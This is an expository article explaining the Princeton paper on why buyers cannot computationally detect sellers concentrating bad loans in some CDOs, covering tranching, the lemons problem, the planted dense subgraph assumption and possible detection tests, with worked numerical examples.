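# Why buyers cannot feasibly detect cherry-picked assets in layered derivatives, and whether chains of AI agents pose the same problem

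## Pooled loans, tranches and the problem of hidden quality

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) gives investors ranked claims on the payments from a pool of debts, such as home mortgages, so some investors lose money only after others have lost everything. Arora, Barak and colleagues (2009) argued in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* that a seller who issues many CDOs at once can concentrate bad loans in some of them, and that no buyer with realistic computing power can detect this, even when every buyer sees exactly which loans went into which CDO. The result depends on an unproven assumption about how hard it is to find dense clusters in random networks.

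Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and Rong Ge are computer scientists, Markus Brunnermeier is an economist, and all four were at Princeton when they wrote the paper. They released it in October 2009 and presented an extended abstract (2010) at a conference in Beijing the following January. They then published a simplified account (2011) in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* and issued a revised working paper (2012). All four versions have the same title. Economists had good reason to expect the opposite result, that pooling loans and slicing up the payments protects buyers from sellers who know more than they do.

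### Pools and tranches

A bank that has lent to home buyers often wants to turn the loans back into cash, partly because regulation makes loans costly to hold. A cautious investor such as a pension fund will not readily buy a single mortgage, because the borrower may default, or may repay early when interest rates have fallen, which is when the old rate is worth most to the lender. So the bank transfers a pool of many loans to a shell company, known as a special purpose vehicle, which sells securities that pay investors from the borrowers' payments. The securities are divided into classes called tranches, each with a fixed priority for receiving payments. The senior tranche is paid first and takes losses last, the junior tranche takes losses first, and mezzanine tranches fall in between.

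Arora and colleagues illustrate this with a bank that holds 100 mortgages. Each one pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults, and the chance of default is 10%, so the pool pays $90 million on average. The bank divides the payments into a senior tranche, which has a claim to the first $80 million, and a junior tranche, which has a claim to the rest. The senior tranche loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about 0.08% by the binomial formula, compared with a 10% chance of default on each mortgage.

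Let *s* be the share of loans in the pool that pay, and let a tranche cover the shares of the pool from α to β. The tranche pays nothing if *s* is at or below α, pays in full if *s* is at or above β, and in between pays the fraction (*s* − α)/(β − α) of its face value. The senior tranche above runs from 0 to 0.8 and the junior tranche from 0.8 to 1. If 15 borrowers default, *s* is 0.85, so the senior tranche pays in full and the junior tranche pays a quarter of its $20 million.

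Now suppose that the bank knows the true default rate and the buyer knows only that it lies between 10% and 15%. With independent defaults, the expected payments are these:

| Default rate | Whole pool | Senior tranche | Junior tranche | Chance that the senior tranche pays in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90 million | $79.999 million | $10.0 million | 99.9% |
| 15% | $85 million | $79.85 million | $5.15 million | 93% |

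The 2011 article gives roughly 99.9% as the chance of full payment at a 15% default rate, but with independent defaults that figure belongs to the 10% rate. The argument still holds, because when the senior tranche falls short at 15%, the average shortfall is only about $2.3 million. The extra defaults at 15% cost the pool $5 million, and the junior tranche absorbs all but about $150,000 of that. A buyer of the senior tranche therefore has little reason to care whether the true default rate is 10% or 15%.

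A CDO need not own any loans. In a credit default swap, one party pays premiums to another, which pays out if a named borrower defaults. The party buying this protection need not have lent the borrower anything. A synthetic CDO pools these swaps instead of loans, so its investors in effect insure a list of debts. The swaps on one borrower can add up to far more than the borrower owes, and the same mortgage can stand behind many different CDOs. For the theory that follows, the distinction between owning loans and insuring them matters little. In both cases someone selects a list of debts, and the investor's payment depends on how many of them default.

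### The lemons problem and DeMarzo's answer

The general theory of sellers who know more than buyers goes back to the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which took the used-car market as its example. In Arora and colleagues' simple numerical version, a working used car is worth $1,000, and 20% of used cars are lemons, which look fine but are worthless. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $800. Owners of working cars will not sell at that price, so they withdraw. Buyers realize that only lemons are left, and trade stops. It can resume if owners of good cars value them at least $200 less than buyers do, for example because they are moving away and need the money. Arora and colleagues call that $200 the lemon cost of the market.

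In Akerlof's own, starker example, car quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at *x*, and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*. If everyone could see quality, the cars would sell. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2, which is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer, so no cars sell at any price.

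Sellers can get around this in several ways, including warranties, repair records, a reputation to protect and pooling. *Complex Financial Products*, a *Communications of the ACM* commentary on the Princeton paper, illustrates pooling with cars. A dealer with 100 cars, each a lemon with probability 0.2, sells the right to use up to 80 of them for about $80,000. This right is the dealer's senior tranche, and its buyer no longer has to worry about any particular car. The numbers are a little optimistic, since the chance that at least 80 of the 100 cars work is only about 56%, but with a right to 70 cars the chance of full delivery would exceed 99%.

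In *The Pooling and Tranching of Securities* (1997, revised 2003, published 2005), the finance economist Peter DeMarzo worked out whether a well-informed seller would choose such a deal. He first shows that a seller who knows what each asset is worth does better selling the assets separately than selling shares in the whole pool, because he can then hold back good assets and sell poor ones freely. Pooling removes that option, but tranching can more than make up for the loss. In DeMarzo's model, each asset pays *X* + *Z*, where the seller has seen *X* and nobody has yet seen *Z*. In a large pool the *Z* parts average out, provided they are not too strongly correlated, and the seller can then create a senior tranche that is nearly free of risk and whose value hardly depends on what he knows.

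Buyers can also learn about loan quality from what the seller keeps. In the mortgage example, a bank whose loans default at 15% can sell the whole pool for $85 million, its true value, to buyers who assume the worst. A bank whose loans default at 10% would lose $5 million that way, so it sells only the senior tranche, for close to $80 million, and keeps the junior one. Buyers infer that its loans are good. This inference is sound only if the bank with bad loans would not do the same, which depends on the junior tranche being worth about $10 million to the good bank and only $5.15 million to the bad one.

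Suppose that a bank values each dollar of expected payment on a retained tranche at δ dollars of cash, with δ below 1 because it prefers cash. Copying the good bank brings the bad bank 80 + 5.15δ million, which is less than 85 million when δ is below about 0.97. The good bank gains by keeping the junior tranche when 80 + 10δ exceeds 85, which requires δ above 0.5. Between those values, only the good bank keeps the junior tranche, so buyers can tell the two apart. DeMarzo's full model also lets the seller choose the best point at which to divide the pool into tranches. Arora and colleagues summarize his result as showing that the lemon cost shrinks towards zero on average as the number of assets grows.

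DeMarzo's seller, however, puts everything into one pool and decides only where to cut it into tranches. A large bank issues many CDOs and also decides which loans go into each, which gives it another way to use its private knowledge. The buyer then has to examine the arrangement of loans across perhaps thousands of securities, rather than a single threshold. That arrangement is public, and the 2009 paper concerns how long it would take to analyze.

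### Solvable in principle, not in practice

Some problems can be solved with certainty by a known procedure, but the procedure takes longer than anyone can wait. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with factoring. Multiplying the primes 7019 and 5683 to get 39888977 takes a minute with pen and paper. Recovering the two primes from 39888977 means trying one candidate divisor after another. A computer does that instantly for an eight-digit number, but the same method could need about 10^500 trials for a 1,000-digit number.

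Cleverer methods exist, but none that runs on an ordinary computer is close to practical at that size. The authors give the time for an *n*-digit number as roughly exp(n^(1/3)) and add that the precise function is more complicated. Taken literally, their formula gives only about 22,000 steps for 1,000 digits, while the full expression for the best known general method gives roughly 10^43. Nobody has proved that a fast method cannot exist, but computer scientists believe it because decades of effort have failed to produce one, and much of electronic commerce relies on that belief. Quantum computers could in theory factor quickly, but the authors set this aside because it seems to have no bearing on the problem their own result uses.

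Computer scientists judge whether a problem is feasible by how the running time grows with the length *n* of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it needs at most *c*·*n*^*k* steps for some constants *c* and *k*. Theorists count such algorithms as feasible, and they count a problem as infeasible if the time needed to solve it grows exponentially. For an input of length 100, an algorithm that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, which takes a thousandth of a second at a billion steps per second. One that takes 2^*n* steps needs about 10^30, which takes some 40 trillion years at the same speed, and each further unit of input doubles the time. Particular cases of a hard problem can still be easy. Factoring is hard in general, for example, but 39888977 is easy to factor. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis is an awkward fit for finance, where people work with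 fixed sizes, and that some algorithms theorists call efficient may be too slow for a bank.

A seller can turn such a problem into a financial product. In the paper's example, a contract contains a 1,000-digit number (10,000 digits in the 2011 article) and pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of that number's factors. The seller made the number by multiplying two primes, so he knows which rates will pay and can estimate the contract's value about as well as he can forecast unemployment. The buyer can read the whole contract but cannot work out which rates will pay, so he cannot estimate its value as well.

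The gap is easy to see with a smaller number, 39888977. Its prime factors end in 9 and 3, so the contract pays if unemployment rounds to 9% or 3%. A buyer who cannot factor the number can still work out from its last digit, 7, that its two prime factors end either in 3 and 9 or in 1 and 7, but he cannot tell which pair is right. If forecasters confidently expect 3%, the contract is worth either nearly its full payout or nearly nothing, and he cannot find out which by researching unemployment.

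Nobody sells this contract, and the paper uses it only to prove that hard-to-price derivatives exist. Its more serious claim is that ordinary CDOs can be hard to price in the same way. This computational limit differs from bounded rationality, an older idea that the social scientist Herbert Simon introduced to describe people who rely on rules of thumb because their time and attention are limited. Professional traders with large sums at stake can be expected to do better than rules of thumb, but they cannot do better than the fastest possible algorithm.

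### Missing data, a wrong model, too much computation

A buyer who overpays for a CDO may have gone wrong for quite different reasons, and what would have helped him differs too.

A buyer may lack data. Before the 2008 crisis, lenders wrote "no documentation" mortgages, and analyzing a pool cannot recover an income that the lender never recorded. Better records and fuller disclosure would solve this problem.

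A buyer may also have good data but a wrong model. The figures for the senior tranche assume independent defaults, which Arora and colleagues call "a big if". If all 100 borrowers instead default together, with probability 10%, the pool still pays $90 million on average, but the senior tranche pays nothing one time in ten and is worth $72 million instead of almost $80 million. The economists Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford showed how much small errors of this kind change CDO prices. Arora and colleagues accept that faulty models probably explain the mispricing before the crisis, but they worry that correct models would not be enough.

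The buyer therefore has a correct model. He knows how often good loans default, that bad ones always do, and roughly how many classes of loan could be bad, and he sees the contents of every CDO. The seller's only advantage is knowing which classes are bad. With unlimited computing power, the buyer could make up for this by checking every possible group of classes for a suspicious concentration in some of the CDOs. Real computers can't do this, so a gap in his data that should cost him almost nothing becomes expensive. Publishing the contents of the pools does not help him, because he already has them.

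Braverman and Pasricha's *The computational hardness of pricing compound options* showed that compound securities can be computationally intractable to price even when no one has private information and the seller isn't hostile. This may leave the advantage with whoever has more computing power.

These failures are hard to tell apart from outside. DeMarzo cites an auction study by Antonio Bernardo and Bradford Cornell in which the bidders for mortgage securities were all sophisticated investors or investment banks, yet the winning bid beat the median bid by more than 17% on average. He takes the gap as a sign of private information, since each firm kept its own pricing model private. Arora and colleagues cite the same figure as evidence that complex securities are hard to price. The gap alone does not show which reading is right, and it would look much the same if some bidders had better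 loan data.

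## How a seller concentrates bad assets in a few pools

In Arora and colleagues' model, the seller's only secret is which of his loans are bad, and he can use it only by choosing which loans go into each pool.

### Classes, pools and lemons

The seller owns assets in *N* classes, with *C* assets in each. A class is a group of similar loans, such as New Jersey mortgages to borrowers within one range of credit scores. Each class is either good or bad (a "lemon"). An asset from a good class defaults with probability 1/2, independently of all the others, while an asset from a lemon class always defaults. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* sets the payment from a good asset that survives at 1/*C*, so a good class pays 1/2 on average. Setting the payment at $1 instead changes only the unit and makes the examples easier to follow.

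The seller knows which classes are lemons. The buyer knows only the two default probabilities and that the number of lemon classes is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2*n*.

The seller now divides his assets into *M* pools of *D* assets each. Every asset goes into exactly one pool, so *MD* = *NC*, and the *D* assets in a pool all come from different classes. This ordinary diversification lets the buyer treat defaults within a pool as independent. All sales are public, so the seller cannot show one buyer a misleading part of the portfolio.

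Suppose a seller has 10 million assets, in 100,000 classes of 100, and divides them into 1,000 pools of 10,000. If 1,000 of the classes are lemons, 1% of the assets are sure to default.

"Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products" draws the arrangement as a network, with a top row of dots for the pools and a bottom row for the asset classes. A line connects a pool to a class whenever the pool contains an asset from that class. This is a bipartite graph, because lines run only between the two rows. Each of the *M* pools has *D* lines and each of the *N* classes has *C*, so the total number of lines is *MD* = *NC*. The buyer can see every line, but only the seller knows which classes are lemons.

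Clustering lemons leaves a detectable pattern only because each class supplies several pools. If every class held a single asset, every bottom dot would have one line, and all divisions into pools would look alike. A seller could then cluster his lemons, and even a buyer with unlimited computing power couldn't detect it. With 100 assets per class, lemon classes that keep turning up together in the same pools form a pattern visible to someone who knows where to look.

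The main definitions and proofs in the 2009 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* use single assets instead of classes. One asset can then appear in several pools, which fits synthetic CDOs because many of them can refer to the same borrower. A mortgage that a bank actually sells can go into only one pool, and the classes cover that case. Zuckerman's *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2010) restates the model with single assets and notes that the Princeton authors switch between the two. The calculation of defaults in any one pool is the same either way.

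### The payoff threshold

Each pool backs one binary CDO, which pays a fixed amount if at most (*D* + *b*)/2 of the pool's assets default, and nothing if more do. Without lemons, *D*/2 assets default on average, so the threshold leaves a safety margin of *b*/2 defaults. The fixed payment equals what the surviving assets bring in when defaults just reach the threshold, so the seller can pay it out of the pool whenever it is due. He keeps the rest of what the pool earns, or all of it if the CDO pays nothing.

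In a pool of 10,000 good assets, 5,000 default on average, with a standard deviation of √*D*/2 = 50. The number of defaults nearly follows a normal distribution. With *b* = 300, the threshold is 5,150 defaults, three standard deviations above the average, and the chance of exceeding it is about 0.13%. If defaults stay within the threshold, the CDO pays $4,850, which is 3% less than the $5,000 the pool earns on average. By accepting that reduction, the buyer cuts his chance of getting nothing to 0.13% from the roughly 50% he would face with *b* = 0.

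### How few lemons are enough

A good asset defaults with probability 1/2 and a lemon always defaults, so replacing a good asset with a lemon adds half a default on average. A pool with *t* lemons therefore has (*D* + *t*)/2 defaults on average. With 300 lemons in the pool of 10,000, the average rises to the threshold of 5,150, and the CDO fails about half the time. With 600, it rises to 5,300, three standard deviations above the threshold, and the CDO fails 99.9% of the time. *Computational Intractability and Asymmetric Information in Financial Derivatives*, the slides for a 2010 conference talk by Arora, Barak and colleagues, gives the rule that if the threshold is 3σ above the average without lemons, 6σ lemons give the pool an even chance of failing. With σ = 50, that is 300 lemons.

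This small number of lemons is enough because random variations in the defaults of good assets largely cancel out. In some pools slightly more than half of the good assets default, and in others slightly fewer, but the typical deviation grows only with the square root of the pool's size. Lemons all increase defaults, so on the order of √*D* of them can add as many defaults as the ordinary variation on which the buyer based his safety margin.

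The 2011 version of *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* compares this with an election in which most people vote at random. If 9,900 voters toss coins and the other 100, 1% of the electorate, agree to vote the same way, their side wins about 84% of the time.

The effect is stronger in larger pools, which ought to be safer because they are better diversified. If the threshold is always three standard deviations above the average, the seller needs 30% of the assets in a pool of 100 to be lemons to give it an even chance of failing. In a pool of 10,000 he needs 3%, and in a pool of a million, 0.3%.

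Real mortgages default far less often than the 50% assumed for good loans, and a lower rate makes it easier to push a pool past its default threshold. If good assets default 10% of the time, a pool of 10,000 has 1,000 defaults on average with a standard deviation of 30, so a threshold three standard deviations above the average is 1,090. Each lemon now adds 0.9 defaults on average, so 100 lemons raise the average to the threshold and give the pool an even chance of failing.

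The number of lemons needed also depends on the safety margin. Arora and colleagues write that even the most senior tranches in practice carry about a 1% risk of loss. In the original example, that risk puts the threshold near 5,116, and about 233 lemons are enough to reach it.

### Where the seller puts his lemons

The paper concerns a seller with many pools, who can overwhelm the safety margin in some of them without changing the total number of lemons. A reader of *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post on the paper from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, made this point in response to another reader, who had objected that nobody needs to know where the bad loans are because the junior tranche takes the first losses whichever loans fail. That objection is correct for a single pool with a known number of lemons.

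In the example, the seller has 100,000 lemon assets. He can spread them evenly, so that each pool gets 100, or put them all into some of the pools and leave the rest clean. The table gives the result for several choices, calculated with the normal approximation.

| Lemons in each rigged pool | Rigged pools | Chance that a rigged pool fails | Expected failures among all 1,000 pools |
|---|---|---|---|
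| 100 (spread evenly) | 1,000 | 2.2% | 22 |
| 200 | 500 | 15% | 78 |
| 300 | 333 | 50% | 166 |
| 400 | 250 | 84% | 212 |
| 500 | 200 | 98% | 197 |
| 600 | 167 | 99.9% | 168 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 101 |

The same lemons cause nearly ten times as many failures when the seller puts 400 in each of 250 pools as when he spreads them evenly across all the pools. Putting more than 400 in a pool wastes lemons, because the pool is already almost certain to fail.

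Because of the normal curve, a pool's chance of failing traces a stretched S when plotted against its number of lemons. The first 100 lemons add 2 percentage points, the third hundred adds 34 and the sixth adds 2 again. Below 300 lemons, each extra lemon raises the chance of failure by more than the one before, so the seller gains by moving lemons from one pool to another. Two pools with 200 lemons each produce 0.31 failures on average, while one pool with 400 and one with none produce 0.85. Above 300, each extra lemon adds less than the last. (The paper swaps the curve's shapes below and above 300, but its conclusion follows from the correct ones.) The seller therefore does best with no lemons in some pools and the same large number in each of the others.

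To find that number, the seller looks for the greatest increase in the chance of failure per lemon. Let *a* be the distance from the average to the threshold in standard deviations, so *a* = 3 here, and let *x* be the distance by which the lemons raise the average, in the same unit, so 100 lemons make *x* = 1. The increase in the chance of failure is Φ(*x* − *a*) − Φ(−*a*), where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls less than *z* standard deviations above its mean. The ratio of this increase to *x* is greatest where

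Φ(*x* − *a*) − Φ(−*a*) = *x* · φ(*x* − *a*),

with φ the height of the bell curve. On a graph, this is the point where a straight line from the start of the S just touches its upper part. For *a* = 3 the solution is about 4.1, or roughly 410 lemons per rigged pool. In their proofs the authors use the equivalent of 600, at which a rigged pool is almost certain to fail.

The seller profits by selling rigged CDOs at the price of randomly pooled ones. A buyer who believes the seller pooled at random, and who allows for all 1,000 lemon classes, still values a CDO at about $4,745 ($4,850 times the 97.8% chance that it pays). A CDO on a pool with 400 lemons is worth about $760. The assets' total earnings are the same however the seller arranges them, so when the CDOs pay out less, he keeps the difference.

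This is also why keeping the junior claim on all 1,000 pools does not deter the seller from rigging some of them, as economists had hoped it would. When he moves a lemon from a clean pool to a rigged one, the rigged pool earns 50 cents less on average and the clean pool earns 50 cents more. The move costs him nothing overall, but it makes the rigged pool less likely to pay the CDO built on it.

The clean pools become slightly safer than buyers expect. About 16 of those 750 pools would fail if the lemons were spread evenly, but only one would fail with no lemons in them. Failures among the other 250 pools rise from about 5 to 211. In a note to the 2011 version, Arora and colleagues call the gain on the clean pools negligible.

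In the network, the rigged pools and the lemon classes form a dense patch. Random pooling would put about 25,000 lines between any 250 pools and the 1,000 lemon classes, but here there are 100,000. A patch this dense might well expose the seller. To keep known search methods from finding it, he has to limit the number of rigged pools and the lemons he puts in them, and distribute the remaining lemons at random. In the paper's construction, he puts *d* assets from lemon classes in each rigged pool and draws the other *D* − *d* at random.

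### What the model simplifies

No market matches this model exactly, and Barak and his co-authors answer several objections in an appendix. Their general defence is that an impossibility result in a simple setting should also hold in a complicated one. Zuckerman agrees that a simpler model makes a negative result stronger. For his own positive result, a way of building pools that a seller cannot rig to much advantage, he uses a more realistic model, since a guarantee of safety has to hold in complicated cases too. Replying to readers of the post at CITP, Barak conceded that he and his co-authors had not thoroughly studied the derivatives actually traded, and he gave the same defence.

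The defence is sound if the complicated setting includes the simple one as a special case, because a fast method for every case would also work for the simple one. It does not show that the portfolios banks actually sell are among the hard cases. Showing that requires a separate justification for each simplification.

The model assumes that an asset pays either in full or nothing, and that the seller never mistakes a good class for a bad one. Neither assumption is essential. Arora and colleagues state that their results for binary CDOs need only a fixed gap between the average payoffs of good and bad classes. If lemons default 75% of the time instead of always, each one adds a quarter of a default on average instead of a half, and the seller needs 600 in the pool of 10,000 instead of 300. He also needs 600 if his lemons always default but half of the classes he suspects are good. A reader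 at CITP raised this second problem, noting that the people who assemble CDOs have imperfect information about the loans. The worse the seller's information, the more suspected lemons he needs, but rigging becomes impractical only when he can barely tell good classes from bad.

The seller must also sell claims on everything he owns. A real bank can hold back its best loans, which is the kind of cherry-picking that DeMarzo studied. The model excludes this so that any gain must come from how the seller places the lemons. Letting him choose what to sell would give him more options.

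The all-or-nothing payoff favours the paper's result more. An ordinary senior tranche on a pool with 600 lemons would fall short by about 150 payments out of 4,850, or 3%, whereas the binary CDO pays nothing. The paper argues that real losses often come in jumps too, because a small shortfall can trigger a downgrade, a price collapse and lawsuits. This fairly describes an investor who has to sell after a downgrade, but an investor who can hold the tranche to the end loses only the 3%. The paper also derives weaker results for ordinary tranches. It leaves out the timing of defaults, which affects what real securities pay, and says that including it would probably make pricing even harder.

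Honest sellers in the model pool assets at random. Real sellers choose loans deliberately to make a portfolio diversified enough, and the model uses randomness as a stand-in for this. This simplification could make tampering look harder or easier to detect than it is. A seller who spread every class as evenly as possible would leave fewer accidental clusters than chance does, so a buyer could notice smaller departures from the pattern. But sellers often work under many constraints, and the paper points out that a seller may not know whether his own pools contain a dense patch.

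A seller may also choose not to rig pools, to protect his reputation. Arora and colleagues accept in their slides that reputation can solve any lemons problem, and say they show only what happens without such outside help. They also cite Alan Greenspan, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, who said in 2008 that he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest made them the best protectors of their own shareholders. Reputation also deters cheating only if buyers learn of it afterwards, and a rigged pool that fails may look like bad luck.

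Independence between classes is the simplification that matters most, because the square-root effect depends on it. The paper extends its results to a Gaussian copula, a standard model of joint defaults in which each asset has a hidden score that determines how much it pays, and the scores follow correlated bell curves. In the paper's version, scores are positively correlated within a class and independent between classes. Lemons must pay less than good assets by at least a fixed fraction on average, and payoffs must not vary too wildly. The paper states that under these conditions a seller can still produce all the losses derived in the simple model. It does not write out a new proof, but says that the old one hardly depends on the exact distribution, because it mostly needs sums of many payoffs to stay close to their average.

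That version leaves out recessions, which hit every class at once. Suppose that the default rate of good assets averages 50% but moves with the economy, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The number of defaults in a pool of 10,000 then has a standard deviation of about 206 instead of 50, and a threshold three standard deviations above the mean is about 5,620. Adding 300 lemons now raises the chance of failure from 0.13% to only about 1%. For a 50% chance of failure, the seller needs about 1,240 lemons, or 12% of the pool. That share hardly falls in larger pools, because the effect of a recession does not average out.

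The paper argues that investors can hedge this common risk cheaply, for instance with an index of prices in the industry, and that each asset's remaining risk is independent across markets. It says its results can be modified to allow for a systemwide correlation, but does not give the modified proof. With a perfect hedge, the seller again needs 300 lemons. Without one, rigging is profitable mainly in bad years. Zuckerman models the common risk as shared factors, such as the state of the economy and of the housing market, and treats defaults as independent once those factors are known. In a year when the economy alone brings a pool close to its threshold, the remaining variation is again about 50 defaults, and 300 lemons determine whether the CDO pays.

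## Why a buyer cannot feasibly find the rigged pools

A seller who concentrates lemons in some of his pools leaves a dense patch in the network of pools and asset classes. Every buyer can see the whole network, but would have to find the patch to avoid the rigged pools. Computer scientists call this the planted dense subgraph problem, and they pose it as a test of whether an algorithm can tell a network with a hidden patch from a random one.

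### Random and planted networks

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* describes two ways of generating a network of *M* pools and *N* classes. In the random version, R, every pool draws its *D* classes at random from all *N*. In the planted version, P, the seller first picks *m* pools to rig and 2*n* classes, both at random. Each rigged pool then draws *d* classes from those 2*n* and its remaining *D* − *d* from all *N*. The other pools draw their classes as in R.

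The buyer receives one network and must decide whether it came from R or P. Theorists measure his success by his advantage, which is the chance that he calls a planted network rigged minus the chance that he calls a random one rigged. A buyer who guesses has an advantage of 0, and one who is never wrong has an advantage of 1.

Counting the pools in which each class appears would expose the lemon classes if the seller made no correction, because the rigged pools take extra assets from them. The seller can compensate by putting slightly fewer lemons in his other pools, and Arora and colleagues adjust the planted network in the same way. Every class then appears about equally often, so the buyer has to look at which classes appear together.

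### What unlimited computing time would reveal

In the earlier example, there are 100,000 classes, of which 1,000 are lemons, and 1,000 pools of 10,000 assets each. Of these pools, 250 are rigged, with 400 lemons in each. A buyer with unlimited time could go through every possible set of 1,000 classes, count how many of its classes each pool contains, and look for a group of pools with far too many. Each check is quick, but there are about 10^2,430 sets. At a billion sets per second, checking them all would take more than 10^2,400 years.

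If he did find such a patch, he could be sure that chance had not produced it. Theorem 2 of the paper concerns patches made of *m* pools and *n* classes, in which each pool has *d* links to those classes. It states that a random network almost certainly contains no such patch if two conditions hold:

- *n* is much smaller than *md*.
- *d*/*D* exceeds *n*/*N* by a factor of at least (*N* + *M*)^ε, for some fixed ε above 0.

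The first condition rules out patches that exist in every network. Taking any *d* classes from each of any *m* pools gives at most *md* different classes, so if *n* is at least *md*, the patch exists whatever the seller did. The second condition requires the patch to be clearly denser than its surroundings.

If the links are random, a given group of *m* pools and a given set of *n* classes have *mnD*/*N* links between them on average. The probability that they have *md* or more is at most about (*N* + *M*)^(−ε*md*). There are at most (*N* + *M*)^(*n*+*m*) ways to choose the pools and the classes. Multiplying these two bounds gives an upper limit on the probability that a patch with that many links exists anywhere, and that limit is tiny when *md* is much larger than *n*.

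In the example, the rigged pools have four times as many links to the lemon classes as chance would produce. For one particular choice of pools and classes, the probability of this many links arising by chance is below 10^−27,600. There are about 10^2,670 choices, so the probability that a random portfolio contains such a patch anywhere is below 10^−24,900. A buyer who found one could therefore rule out chance.

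### The densest subgraph assumption

Arora and colleagues assume that a buyer limited to polynomial time can do no better than guess. Under their densest subgraph assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell R from P with an advantage above any fixed positive number, as long as the sizes meet the following conditions. Here "≪" means that the ratio of the left side to the right side shrinks to zero as the market grows, and δ is a fixed positive number.

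- *N* ≪ *MD*, so each class supplies a growing number of pools.
- *d* is about √*D*, apart from logarithmic factors. This is roughly the number of lemons that a seller needs to make a pool fail.
- *n* is at least *N*^(0.5+δ) and *m* is at least *M*^(0.5+δ), so the patch is fairly large.
- (*md*²/*n*)² ≪ *MD*²/*N*, so the patch is not too dense.

When *d* is near √*D*, the last condition keeps *m*, the number of pools a seller can rig, below roughly *n*√(*M*/*N*). The paper sets *m* as close to that limit as possible, because more rigged pools mean larger losses for buyers.

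Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and Avi Wigderson had already proposed a similar assumption as a basis for encryption, with smaller patches and a second assumption. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they state theirs in almost the strongest form that known algorithms allow, since they are not building a cryptosystem. If someone finds a better algorithm, the losses a seller can hide will shrink.

### Tests that a buyer could run

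According to the paper, rating agencies relied on simulations of defaults in the pools. These simulations do not search for patches. An appendix describes several methods that do, but they all need a complete list of everything the seller has sold.

The simplest method compares pools two at a time and counts the classes they share. Two random pools share *D*²/*N* classes on average, with a standard deviation of about *D*/√*N*. Two rigged pools share roughly *d*²/2*n* more. If *d* is about √*D*, this excess is only *D*/2*n*, which is much smaller than the standard deviation whenever *n* is much larger than √*N*. This is why the assumption sets a lower limit on *n*.

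Many weak signals can still add up. In the example with 250 rigged pools, two honest pools share 1,000 classes on average, with a standard deviation of 28, and two rigged ones share about 1,091. In an honest portfolio, about 350 of the 499,500 pairs would share at least that many by chance, compared with more than 15,000 in the rigged portfolio. A buyer with a laptop could therefore spot the arrangement that brings the seller the most failures.

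Two pools that share two classes form a four-cycle, a loop that runs from one pool to a class, on to the second pool, and back through the other class. Counting all the four-cycles in the network combines the evidence from all pairs of pools.

The condition (*md*²/*n*)² ≪ *MD*²/*N* follows from comparing the expected count with its random variation. There are about *M*²/2 pairs of pools and *N*²/2 pairs of classes, and a four-cycle needs four links, each of which exists with probability *D*/*N*. A random network therefore has about

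(*M*²/2)(*N*²/2)(*D*/*N*)⁴ = *M*²*D*⁴/4*N*²

four-cycles. When four-cycles are rare and nearly independent, their number varies with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the average, which is *MD*²/2*N*. That is the noise.

In the planted network, there are about *m*²/2 pairs of rigged pools and (2*n*)²/2 pairs of lemon classes, and each link between them exists with probability *d*/2*n*. These produce about

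(*m*²/2)(4*n*²/2)(*d*/2*n*)⁴ = *m*²*d*⁴/16*n*²

extra four-cycles. The excess lies below the noise when *m*²*d*⁴/16*n*² is smaller than *MD*²/2*N*, or equivalently when (*md*²/*n*)² is smaller than 8*MD*²/*N*. Theorists ignore the constant 8, and what remains is the condition in the assumption. (The appendix derives a different noise term, from pairs of four-cycles that share one link. That term arises because the total number of links can vary in the appendix's model, and it is the smaller of the two at the sizes discussed below.)

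**Semidefinite programming.** Finding the densest patch of a given size exactly takes too long, but semidefinite programming, a kind of optimization that runs in polynomial time, gives an upper limit on how many links such a patch can have. For random networks, that limit is on the order of √(*Dmn*). The test works if the patch's link count, *md*, exceeds that limit. When *d* is near √*D*, this requires more rigged pools than lemon classes. The four-cycle condition already rules that out if there are fewer pools than classes.

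**Log-density.** *Detecting High Log-Densities* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2010) gives the most powerful method in the appendix. A network of *n* nodes has log-density α if its nodes have *n*^α links on average, so a network of a million nodes with 1,000 links each has a log-density of 1/2. The algorithm detects a hidden group whenever the group's log-density β is higher than the network's, in a time that grows as *n*^(O(1/(β−α))). This time is polynomial for any fixed gap between β and α, but becomes very long as the gap closes.

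The algorithm counts small tree-shaped patterns. At a log-density of 2/3, for example, it takes every set of three nodes and counts the neighbours that all three share. In a random network, no three nodes share more than a few neighbours, but a dense enough hidden group contains three nodes that share many. Patterns with longer chains cover other log-densities.

The algorithm doesn't extend directly to a network with two kinds of node, but to be safe, Arora and colleagues also require log *d*/log *m* to be less than log *D*/log *M* and log *d*/log *n* to be less than log *D*/log *N*.

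Patterns of this kind also help in the example. Suppose the seller knows about the first two tests and rigs only 14 of his 1,000 pools, still with 400 lemons in each. The extra overlap between pairs is then about as large as the chance variation, so comparing pairs reveals little. But four random pools share 10 classes on average, while four rigged ones share about 34. In an honest portfolio, the chance that at least one group of four pools shares 40 or more classes is about 3%. Among the 14 rigged pools, nearly 200 groups of four would share that many. Checking every group in the portfolio takes about 1.7 trillion simple steps, or half an hour at a billion steps per second. To pass this test too, the seller would have to rig only about five pools or put fewer lemons in each, and fewer lemons would make a pool much less likely to fail.

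### The paper's own sizes, at a million classes

For CDOs built from other CDOs, Arora and colleagues choose *M* = *N*^0.8, *D* = *N*^0.3, *n* = *N*^0.8, *m* = *N*^0.7 and *d* = 6√*D*. They write that these sizes seem difficult for current algorithms and that all the sizes they use satisfy their list of conditions.

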